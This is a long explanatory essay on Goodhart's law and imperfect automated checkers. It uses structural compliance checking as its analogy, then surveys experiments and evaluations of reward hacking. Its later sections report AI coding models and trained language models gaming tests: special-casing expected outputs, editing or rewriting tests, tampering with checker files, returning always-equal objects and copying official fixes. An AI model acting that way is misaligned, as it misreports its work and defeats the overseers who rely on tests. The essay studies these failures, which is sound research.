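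Their remedy is to correct each estimate with Bayes' rule before choosing. Suppose the frames' real strengths vary with a standard deviation of 10% around the average, and the calculation's error has a standard deviation of 5%. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a frame's real advantage is 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of its calculated advantage. A frame that seems 30% stronger than average is probably about 24% stronger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat for this reason. However, the correction works only if someone knows how large the errors are for the frames the search returns.

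That knowledge usually comes from ordinary frames, and a search can move far away from them, a problem called extremal Goodhart. In one version, the checker uses a simplified formula that is accurate for ordinary designs but increasingly wrong for unusual ones. For example, when a column leans slightly, the load on top bends it further, which multiplies the original sideways movement by about 1/(1 − P/Pc), where P is the load and Pc is the load at which the column buckles. An engineer's thick column might carry 3% of its buckling load, so a checker that ignores this effect underestimates the movement by only about 3%. Halving the width of a square column divides its buckling load by 16. The same load is then 48% of the buckling load, and the real movement is almost twice what the checker calculates. A trial on frames with thick columns would not reveal this larger error.

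In the other version, the behaviour changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it can handle. A long concrete beam carries its load by bending, but a short, deep one carries it more like an arch, so the usual bending formula no longer applies. The clear-span clause that Jiang and colleagues' physics engine did not test keeps beams long enough, relative to their depth, for the formula to apply.

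Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts directly on a sign of quality. Suppose careful engineers both design good connections and fill in every line of the connection schedule, the list of bolts and bars at each joint. A complete schedule is a fair sign of good connections, so a programmer makes the checker require one. A generator that receives the message "schedule incomplete" can fill the blank lines with standard values. The frame then passes, but its connections are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are long, but a search for long answers produces more words without more information.

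Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with a different goal. Suppose a contractor supplies the generator and earns a share of any savings. If the contractor learns that the checker never tests diagonal wind, it can supply a generator that saves steel by reducing resistance to diagonal wind. The owner then picks the cheapest accepted frame, unaware that it is the one that suits the contractor. Paying for savings can have this effect even if the contractor did not set out to deceive anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

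*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" kind in this classification covers too much to be useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because with ordinary noise a frame with a higher calculated strength is still likely to be stronger, so the regularity weakens but doesn't collapse. But the owner of an unsound frame has the same problem whichever mechanism produced it, and all four can operate in a single search. Of the kinds that need no opponent, the extremal kind is probably the most serious for a compliance checker, since neither a Bayesian correction nor a trial on past projects deals with it.

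### Why the largest errors matter most

With ordinary noise, a more intensive search returns a frame that is weaker than it seems but still stronger than before, while with other kinds of error it can return a worse frame. The outcome depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare.

Suppose real strengths have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the calculation's error is normal with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 100 frames will have a calculated strength of about 128 and a real strength of about 122. The best of 100,000 will have a calculated strength of about 149 and a real strength of about 139. The larger search widens the gap between calculated and real strength from about 6 to about 10, but it still finds a frame whose real strength is about 17 higher.

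The software could also have a rare fault. For one frame in 10,000, it misreads a unit and adds a random amount to the calculated strength, far more than any real difference between frames. A search over 100 frames has only a 1% chance of including a faulty result, so its outcome is almost as good as before. A search over 100,000 frames is almost certain to include at least one, and includes about ten on average. The frame with the largest error then wins, whatever its real strength. That real strength averages 100, so the owner searches a thousand times more frames and gets one no better than a frame picked at random.

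In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove general results of this kind. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error that doesn't depend on G. They then keep only the designs with the highest M and ask whether M still gives any information about G as the selection becomes stricter.

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Result of stricter selection |
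|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, while its correlation with the measure fades very slowly |
| Uniform between two limits | Exponential | The goal improves and then levels off |
| Uniform between two limits | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the average for unselected designs |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an almost perfect guide |
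| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The measure and the goal become negatively correlated |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the Goodhart effect weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. A heavy-tailed error, such as one that follows a power law, produces the strong effect. Very large errors are still rare, but much less rare than in a normal distribution, so a huge error is the most likely explanation for a very high score.

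They also give a rough warning for errors with a heavy tail. Even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, which most engineers would consider excellent, keeping less than the top 14% of designs can be counterproductive. A search that keeps only the best of 10,000 frames keeps the top 0.01%. In their example with two power laws, however, the harm began only at a far stricter selection.

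These results assume that the error doesn't depend on the goal. That is doubtful for a building, where thin columns may make a frame weaker and its strength easier to overestimate. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, stricter selection still improves the goal without limit. But in one of their heavy-tailed examples, where large errors go together with low values of the goal, stricter selection drives the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. So heavier tails aren't always worse when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance for every design, but the worst designs have the heaviest-tailed errors. This is enough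 to make the average value of the goal fall without limit as selection gets stricter.

It is hard to say which case describes a real checker. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the errors of reward models, which are programs that learn to score a language model's answers, and found them consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring for learned scores. But a compliance checker with a blind spot ignores an entire requirement, so its error can be as large as the requirement is important.

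In the cost example, no sound frame costs less than 100 thousand euros, but some accepted violators cost as little as 80 thousand. The best scores therefore belong only to violators, much as the highest scores come from large errors in the heavy-tailed case. The chance that the returned frame is sound falls from 99.9% with one accepted frame to less than 0.4% with 10,000.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will become harmful. The paper is about general-purpose AI, but the claim is plausible for compliance checkers too, since an owner who knew where the largest errors were would correct them. The paper also treats the strong, harmful effect as the plausible default. The theorems don't establish that, because they give mild results for some distributions and bad ones for others, and nobody can tell which applies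 without information about the errors.

### When the argument fails

The problem that Bayes' rule describes disappears when most candidates comply. If 90% of candidates comply and the generator returns the first frame that passes, only about one returned frame in 900 is noncompliant, and a longer search doesn't change this. But a high share of compliant candidates gives little protection if the generator looks for the cheapest design that passes. In the cost example, 90% of the candidates comply, and the search still returns a noncompliant design almost every time.

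The cost argument fails if violating the requirement saves no money. Suppose the accepted violators cost between 100 and 120 thousand euros, exactly like the compliant frames. Each of the N accepted frames is then equally likely to be the cheapest, so the chance that the cheapest is a violator stays at 0.11% for every N. This is the case for some rules, such as those on where to place smoke detectors. Installing a detector in the wrong place on a ceiling costs about as much as installing it in the right place, so a search for low cost does not favor the mistake.

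The saving doesn't have to be large, however. If the accepted violators cost between 99 and 120 thousand euros, a violation can save at most about 1% of the price, yet the cheapest of 10,000 accepted frames is still a violator about 41% of the time. Small savings matter because a thorough search finds compliant frames that cost barely more than 100 thousand, so a violator can be the cheapest frame even if it costs only slightly less than that.

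The argument also fails if the generator can't reach any design that the checker wrongly accepts, most clearly when the checker makes no false acceptances. Stroebl and colleagues put programs that check mathematical proofs in this class. Resampling against such a program is safe because a bad proof will fail however many times the generator tries. This holds only if the program has no bugs and the theorem as stated matches what its author intended. The neural-network verifiers tested by Zombori and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues were supposed to offer similar guarantees.

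A generator with few choices can be safe even with an imperfect checker. If it can only pick beams from a catalogue of 50 standard types, engineers can test every type, and the search can't produce an untested one. But restricting the choices helps only if someone has examined those that remain. Jiang and colleagues' search chose mainly among column widths, and with one language model many of the accepted buildings still broke the clear-span clause.

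## Selecting flaws, learning to exploit them, and tampering with the checker

In the calculations above, the generator stays the same, and the search only decides which frame to keep. But training on the checker's verdicts changes the generator, and a generator that can write to the checker's files might change the checker. People often call all three gaming the checker, though they are different.

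Selection keeps flawed designs that the generator already produced. If one in 1,000 of its frames has slender corner columns that the checker wrongly accepts, a search may return one of those frames, but the generator will still produce them at the same rate in the next search.

In learned exploitation, training on the checker's verdicts makes the generator produce flawed designs more often or produce new kinds of flaws. After training, the same generator might put slender corner columns on 400 of every 1,000 frames.

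Tampering means changing the checker, its inputs or its records instead of the design. A generator might raise the permitted deflection in the checker's settings, or enter a lighter roof than the one in the drawings. A generator can learn to tamper during training, just as it can learn to use slender columns, so a single case may involve both learning and tampering.

The repair depends on the cause. If selection produced the flawed frames, the owner can fix the checker and search again. But a generator that has learned to exploit a blind spot will keep proposing the same flawed frames, and they will pass any other checker with that blind spot.

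### How to tell them apart

An engineer can distinguish selection from learned exploitation by sampling designs from the generator before and after training, running both samples through the same checker, and examining the accepted designs with a stricter test. Under selection alone, the same flaws appear in about the same share of accepted designs in both samples. The engineer should compare shares rather than counts, because training makes every kind of accepted design more common. Suppose the checker accepts 200 of 1,000 frames before training, 20 of them unsound, and 900 of 1,000 afterwards. If 90 of the 900 are unsound, the share is still 10%, and training has not favoured unsound frames over sound ones. If 450 are unsound, the share has risen to 50%, which shows that training has favoured unsound frames.

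Tampering leaves different evidence. The engineer can compare the checker's files and inputs with the originals, then run the finished design on a clean copy of the checker. A frame that passed only because of tampering will fail on the clean copy, while one that passed because of a blind spot will pass again.

### An experiment in which training only selected errors

Rajan's audit showed that test suites accept wrong programs, but it did not show what happens to a model trained on those tests. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the main questions and analysis in advance. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model for writing code, and the training tasks were 250 short problems from MBPP. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other set, it had to pass the extra tests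 from the extended version of MBPP, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang did five runs of 400 training steps with each set of tests, using different random seeds.

Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and flagged a task as leaky if some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This flagged 77 of the 250 tasks. During training on the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on leaky tasks were false acceptances, against 2.1% on the other tasks. An audit that takes little compute can therefore predict fairly well where a checker will reward the wrong designs.

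The original tests rewarded about 59% of attempts and the extra tests about 50%, a gap of 8.37 points. Almost none of this gap reflected a difference in skill. Zhang gave both groups of models 292 tasks that neither had trained on and scored them with extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap of less than 1.5 points. However, both groups gained only about two points from training, so even a gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the benefit.

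Exploitation did not grow either. Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests were false acceptances. The share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Zhang also compared 11 recurring errors before and after training. For nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among false acceptances before training as after it. The model was already making these mistakes, and the weak tests let them through, as we would expect from selection.

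Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false acceptances and judged 47.6% to be genuinely wrong programs, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In other cases the extra tests had rejected correct code, used an invalid input or run out of time.

It is a little surprising that the share didn't grow, because training sometimes favoured wrong programs. The model writes eight programs for a task, and training makes the ones that pass more likely and the ones that fail less likely. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, training reinforces them equally. But in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so training reinforced only wrong programs.

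Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, showed similar differences between leaky and clean tasks. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again detected no growth. The deepseek result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time. Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and runs of this length.

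### An experiment in which training taught a shortcut

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker only tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes, even though it doesn't explain why they go east.

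To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues developed isomorphic perturbation testing. They first check the model's answer on the original puzzle. Then they rename every train and car, without changing their colours or other properties, and check the same answer again. The red-car rule still works because the cars are still red, but the answer "train0 goes east" fails because train0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second is a shortcut. The method needs only the answer, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

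GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced no shortcuts. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained with automatically checked rewards, produced many. Across all models, 40 shortcuts appeared in the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1".

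These models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and one with a checker that also applied the renaming test. With the original checker, a gap opened partway through training between the rewards the model earned and those it would have earned under the renaming test, and it kept widening. The gap began at about step 250, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors in training. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The first model learned to exploit its checker, since it used the shortcut more often as training went on.

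Isomorphic testing only catches answers that depend on something irrelevant, in this case the names. A long rule that identifies each eastbound train by its unique mix of colours and lengths would still pass after the renaming. The idea also applies to structural checkers. If the wind at a site is equally strong from every direction, a frame's safety does not depend on where north is in the drawing. An engineer could rotate the model by 45 degrees and run the checker again, which would expose a frame that resists wind only from the two directions the checker tests.

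### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Other researchers put known errors into a checker and observed how they affected training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with probability p, reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts at a task. They redrew the errors each time a task came up.

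The method they used scores each attempt by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Reversing all the results turns each advantage A into −A. On average the training signal is therefore

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, the signal still points in the right direction with 60% of its normal strength, and at p = 0.5 it vanishes. This is consistent with the results of Plesner and colleagues, whose average score on held-out tasks stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free score at up to 20% noise and was about two points lower at 30%. The interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of more than one point is possible.

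Plesner and colleagues note that this experiment does not model persistent blind spots. In a separate test, they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a weak 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's real score peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.900 for training on the real tests. The real score then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. They ran this test only once, but the pattern is what one would expect if the trained model were learning the judge's errors.

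Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task a computer can check exactly, and deliberately inserted errors into the checker. Both models started with about 20% of answers right.

| Checker used in training | Right answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Right answers, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
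| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did much less harm than accepting every answer that contained a particular word, such as "python", even when few answers contained that word at first. This is because a model can learn to write the word but can't learn to cause a random error.

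The two words had different effects because the model tends to behave differently after each one. A model that starts with "Certainly" usually goes on to do the arithmetic properly. The checker then accepts every answer, so the model stops improving but keeps most of its ability. A model that writes "python" tends to produce a program and then make up the program's output, so training on that word leads it to make up answers instead of calculating them.

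Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage of answers containing the trigger under an error-free checker. They repeated the training with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. When the conditional advantage was negative, phrases that were common at first made the model collapse, while rare ones mostly disappeared before they did any harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first.

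A trigger has no effect if the model never produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as well as with a perfect checker. The trigger must also earn the reward reliably enough. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the error, probably because right answers always earn the reward, so ordinary arithmetic soon earns more than the trigger does.

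The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the training result. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only above the right answer, or only below it. This removed about half of its errors, but training produced worse results, especially for OLMo. The one-sided checker probably pushed the model to aim too high or too low.

### Learning to tamper

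*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task that makes tampering easy to measure. The task is based on the game Countdown, in which a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. Khalifa and colleagues check the answer against the original puzzle, so they know exactly when a model has passed the test without solving the puzzle.

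Eight models were trained with only the test result and a small formatting bonus as the reward. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper with the checker, while the others got better at the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then tried a common shortcut, training the models to imitate a stronger model first. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had tampered in about 1.2% of these, and the filter could not catch them because it relied on the same test. After imitating these solutions, the models that had resisted tampering still almost never did it. But during the later training on test results, tampering by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose until it peaked at 80–90% of attempts. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered solutions before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B's tampering stayed near zero throughout.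 *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with tampering in 10% of the examples, and a model trained only on the test result again quickly learned to exploit it.

The examples also influenced how the models tampered. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had not seen them, always changed the target.

The habit also spread to other tasks, such as HumanEval, where the models saw up to three tests per problem. There, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing programs that merely copied expected answers rose from 3% to 38%. Copying answers is special-casing rather than tampering, so the model had learned something broader than how to edit one test file. However, a language model labelled the programs, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers. Locking the test file would have prevented the models from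 rewriting tests, but not from copying answers. Deployed coding models have done both.

### What could reconcile the results

These results most likely differ because some errors can be exploited on every task and others on only one. In Zhang's experiment, each weak test belongs to a single task, so a wrong program that passes it is no use on the next. In the other experiments, one habit works on every task, whether it is listing trains by name, writing "python" or making the test always pass. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it.

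If this is right, Zhang's result is less reassuring for compliance checkers than it looks. A structural checker that never tests diagonal wind has the same weakness on every building, so a generator trained against it can exploit that weakness repeatedly. Zhang's result applies better to errors confined to one project, such as a wrong soil value.

The amount of training also differs more than the number of steps suggests. Egashira and colleagues used 256 attempts per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 attempts per run. Zhang's 2,821 false acceptances were 8.82% of all attempts in five runs, which implies only about 6,400 attempts per run. With eight attempts at a time, each task came up about three times, which gave the model little chance to learn an error that works on a single task. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, it took about 50 steps, or 12,800 attempts, before almost every wrong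 answer was a near miss that the checker accepted. Zhang's 800-step runs were probably about that long, so they might have revealed an error that was equally easy to exploit on every task.

Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Qwen model that learned to write "python" had only 1.7 billion parameters, about the same as Zhang's. Larger models may still find subtler errors that small ones miss. Nobody has yet repeated Zhang's comparison with a large model, or with enough training for each task to come up hundreds of times, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the type of error and how much from the short training.

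Some differences between models have no good explanation. Llama-3.1-8B imitated the same tampered solutions as Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, but almost never tampered afterwards. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that earlier training may be responsible but did not test this. The question matters for the field because 44 of the 46 studies that train a model in Gupta and Joshi's survey use one from the Qwen family.

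## Evidence from coding models that special-case or edit tests

The training experiments mostly used small models and checkers whose weaknesses the researchers had chosen or planted. Coding tools built for practical use provide more evidence. In coding, the program is the design and the test suite is the checker. Anyone can easily find out later whether a pass was wrong by writing a new test and running the accepted program again. Nobody can retest an office building this way, and its worst earthquake may come 50 years after the checker accepted its frame.

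### Repair tools that deleted the problem

The record begins before language models, with automated program repair. A repair tool takes a program that fails at least one test in its test suite and tries small changes, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program, until every test passes. GenProg, one such tool, used a genetic algorithm for this search, as the earliest design generators did. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs.

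Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They reran each patched program on the test inputs and compared its outputs with the correct ones, then checked whether the patches that passed had actually fixed the bug.

| Tool | Patches examined | Right output on every test | Correct |
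|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg counted most of the patches as passing when they should have failed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a program that produced the wrong image could pass. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched PHP interpreter. A bad patch could crash the script, and GenProg counted the crash as a pass.

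Even a checker without these faults would have accepted many wrong patches. Of the 181 patches that gave the right output on every test, only 12 were correct, and 163 did no more than a single deletion would, such as removing a block of code or making a function stop early. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by disabling the feature. One libtiff bug was a badly written safety check. The patches removed the check and reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

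Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality, to find out how much the more elaborate searches had achieved. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, doing at least as well as any of the other tools.

The researchers also corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained few correct patches. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's. When so few candidates are correct, Bayes' rule implies that most accepted ones will be wrong unless the checker almost never accepts a wrong patch. GenProg involved no training, so this effect came from selection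 alone.

Qi and colleagues point out that the same weak tests may be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want to fix it. The same applies to the city's checker, whose ten-year record comes from engineers' frames.

### Patches that fail new tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used a second set of tests to judge whether patches were correct, instead of relying on people, who can disagree. They collected 998 faulty programs that students wrote for six short assignments in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and a program generated most of the other to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution.

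The repair tools had access only to the instructor's tests. The median GenProg patch passed all of these but only 75% of the tests in the other suite, and the result for RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) was the same. Patches were worse when the tools had fewer tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, RSRepair tended to break more than it fixed.

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. GenProg used the automatically generated suite to repair a student's program that was almost right. The patched program returned the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and the third number was the median in that test, so the patch passed. But for 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returned 8, while the student's original had correctly returned 6.

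Patches built on that suite did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built on the instructor's tests did on that suite. Yet the suite exercised every branch of the instructor's solution, which many programmers would regard as thorough. Testing a structural checker by trying every clause of a building code once would be similarly weak.

The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but not the tests themselves, and their final programs' results on the second suite did not differ significantly from those of the tools' patches. A person or a tool that revises a program until it passes a fixed set of tests may therefore end up with one that passes only those tests.

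### What newer models do to pass

Language models can write far better patches than GenProg, but they can also find more ways to pass tests without solving the problem. In February 2025, Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, disclosing that the model sometimes special-cased tests. Usually the model wrote code that just returned the expected test values, and occasionally it changed the tests to match its code. This tended to happen after several genuine attempts had failed, or when the tests contradicted each other.

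METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that tells the time, which misled the program that scored its work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found such exploits in 30.4% of o3's runs on the RE-Bench tasks and 0.7% on the HCAST tasks. METR suggested that the model's ability to see the scoring function on RE-Bench could partly explain the difference. If so, the rate depends on how much the generator knows about its checker.

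Developers have also found this behaviour during training. Luo, Luu and colleagues cite a DeepSeek report that models in the company's production training looked for answers through unintended paths in their working environment. DeepSeek responded with stricter controls on files and network access.

The rates in ordinary evaluations can be much lower. Hamin and Edelman (2025) searched past logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug reports that Rajan audited, models successfully gamed the tests in at least 0.2% of logs, for example by disabling the statements that would have reported failures. In another 0.1%, they found the solution in a newer version of the code. The highest rate, at least 4.8%, came from an internal set of security tasks. A model was supposed to break into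 a server through a particular weakness, but it could also pass by crashing the server with a flood of requests.

All these figures are lower bounds because they count only what the log search found. They also don't depend on the model's intent. NIST argues that passing a test in a way its designers didn't intend makes the measurement less valid, even if the model broke no explicit rule.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

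In most evaluations, someone has to read the code to decide whether a pass was legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written description, so that a program that follows the description can't pass. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in one test, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected answer.

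Zhong and colleagues instructed the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass violates the description, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. They made 349 tasks in each version from SWE-bench Verified, which uses large projects with many files, and 103 in each version from LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming problems. They removed SWE-bench tasks that the official fix or an unchanged program could pass. The model could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times.

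GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The models passed the tests in four ways. They edited the tests, or special-cased them by recognising a test's exact input and returning the expected answer. They also returned objects that compared as equal to whatever the test checked them against, or counted the test's calls to the program and gave a different answer the second time. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes on conflicting tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

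Locking the test files has limited value because only the first method involves tampering with them. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, the cheating rate fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mainly edited tests, but the other methods still worked. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, probably because honest programmers use tests to learn what a vague description means.

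The wording of the instructions also affected cheating rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, although every version forbade changing the tests. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Strict instructions had less effect on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. Letting models end the task by asking for a person to intervene worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

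A language model that reviews another model's work is itself a checker, and it can also accept cheating. Given the record of the work, such a reviewer caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case it missed, the task was to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and explained that this preserved compatibility with older versions. The reviewer accepted the explanation.

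### Passes that copy the answer

Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied 3,810 passing runs on ordinary tasks from five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't come from a real solution to the intended task. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if there is evidence that the model deliberately exploited the task and that this affected its grade. Language models made these judgements, and a second model challenged each one. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs. They agreed with each other on 31, and the language models gave the same verdict on all 31.

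The highest rates came from SWE-bench Pro, another set of tasks from real software projects.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rates rose steeply and then fell with the newest models, but the fall doesn't establish that developers have solved the problem. In many of the violations, the model found the official fix in the project's version history, which the benchmark's designers had left accessible. Luo, Luu and colleagues did not ensure that all models had the same access to this history or to the internet, so the newest models may have had less opportunity to commit violations. The choice of tasks accounts for a smaller part of the fall. Claude Fable 5's rate drops from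 73% to 67% when only the 36 tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 also passed are counted.

Excluding unearned passes can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, passed all 104 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 96. Without the unearned passes, GPT-5.6 Sol keeps 31 and GPT-6 Astra keeps 92. The 31 is a minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of the other tasks if it hadn't found the answers.

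A copied official fix is still a correct program, though it misleads anyone who wants to know how good the model is. Similarly, a copied building frame that suits the site will stand as well as an original one. Most of the violations on SWE-bench Pro are therefore better evidence that a model will use whatever information about the answer it can reach than that checkers accept faulty work.

Other unearned passes are closer to the building problem. In one case, the model had the first six characters of the right answer. It used an invented constant to calculate a result that started with those characters, and it received full credit. In other cases, including 29 of the 31 unearned passes by GPT-5.1 Codex, there was too little evidence that the model had exploited anything on purpose. Counting only deliberate exploits would have missed nearly all of that model's unearned passes.

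### Do impossible tasks overstate the problem?

The ImpossibleBench rates come from contrived tasks, whereas in ordinary work the tests usually agree with the description and an honest solution exists. A developer who finds that a test contradicts a description might also reasonably trust the test, because descriptions are often out of date. This may partly explain why GPT-5 passed more of the one-off tasks than the conflicting ones. A model that writes a program to return 3 instead of 2 in a one-off task could be trying to do what the project wants, but a conflicting task requires both values for the same input, which rules out an honest solution.

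The objection is right that the 54% rate on impossible tasks can't be compared directly with the 0.2% rate on ordinary tasks, because the 54% is the chance of a false pass when no genuine pass exists. Suppose a generator designs frames for 100 sites, and at two of them no compliant frame fits within the client's budget. If it finds a false pass in 54% of such cases, it will return about one bad frame per 100 sites, but every frame it returns for those two sites will be bad.

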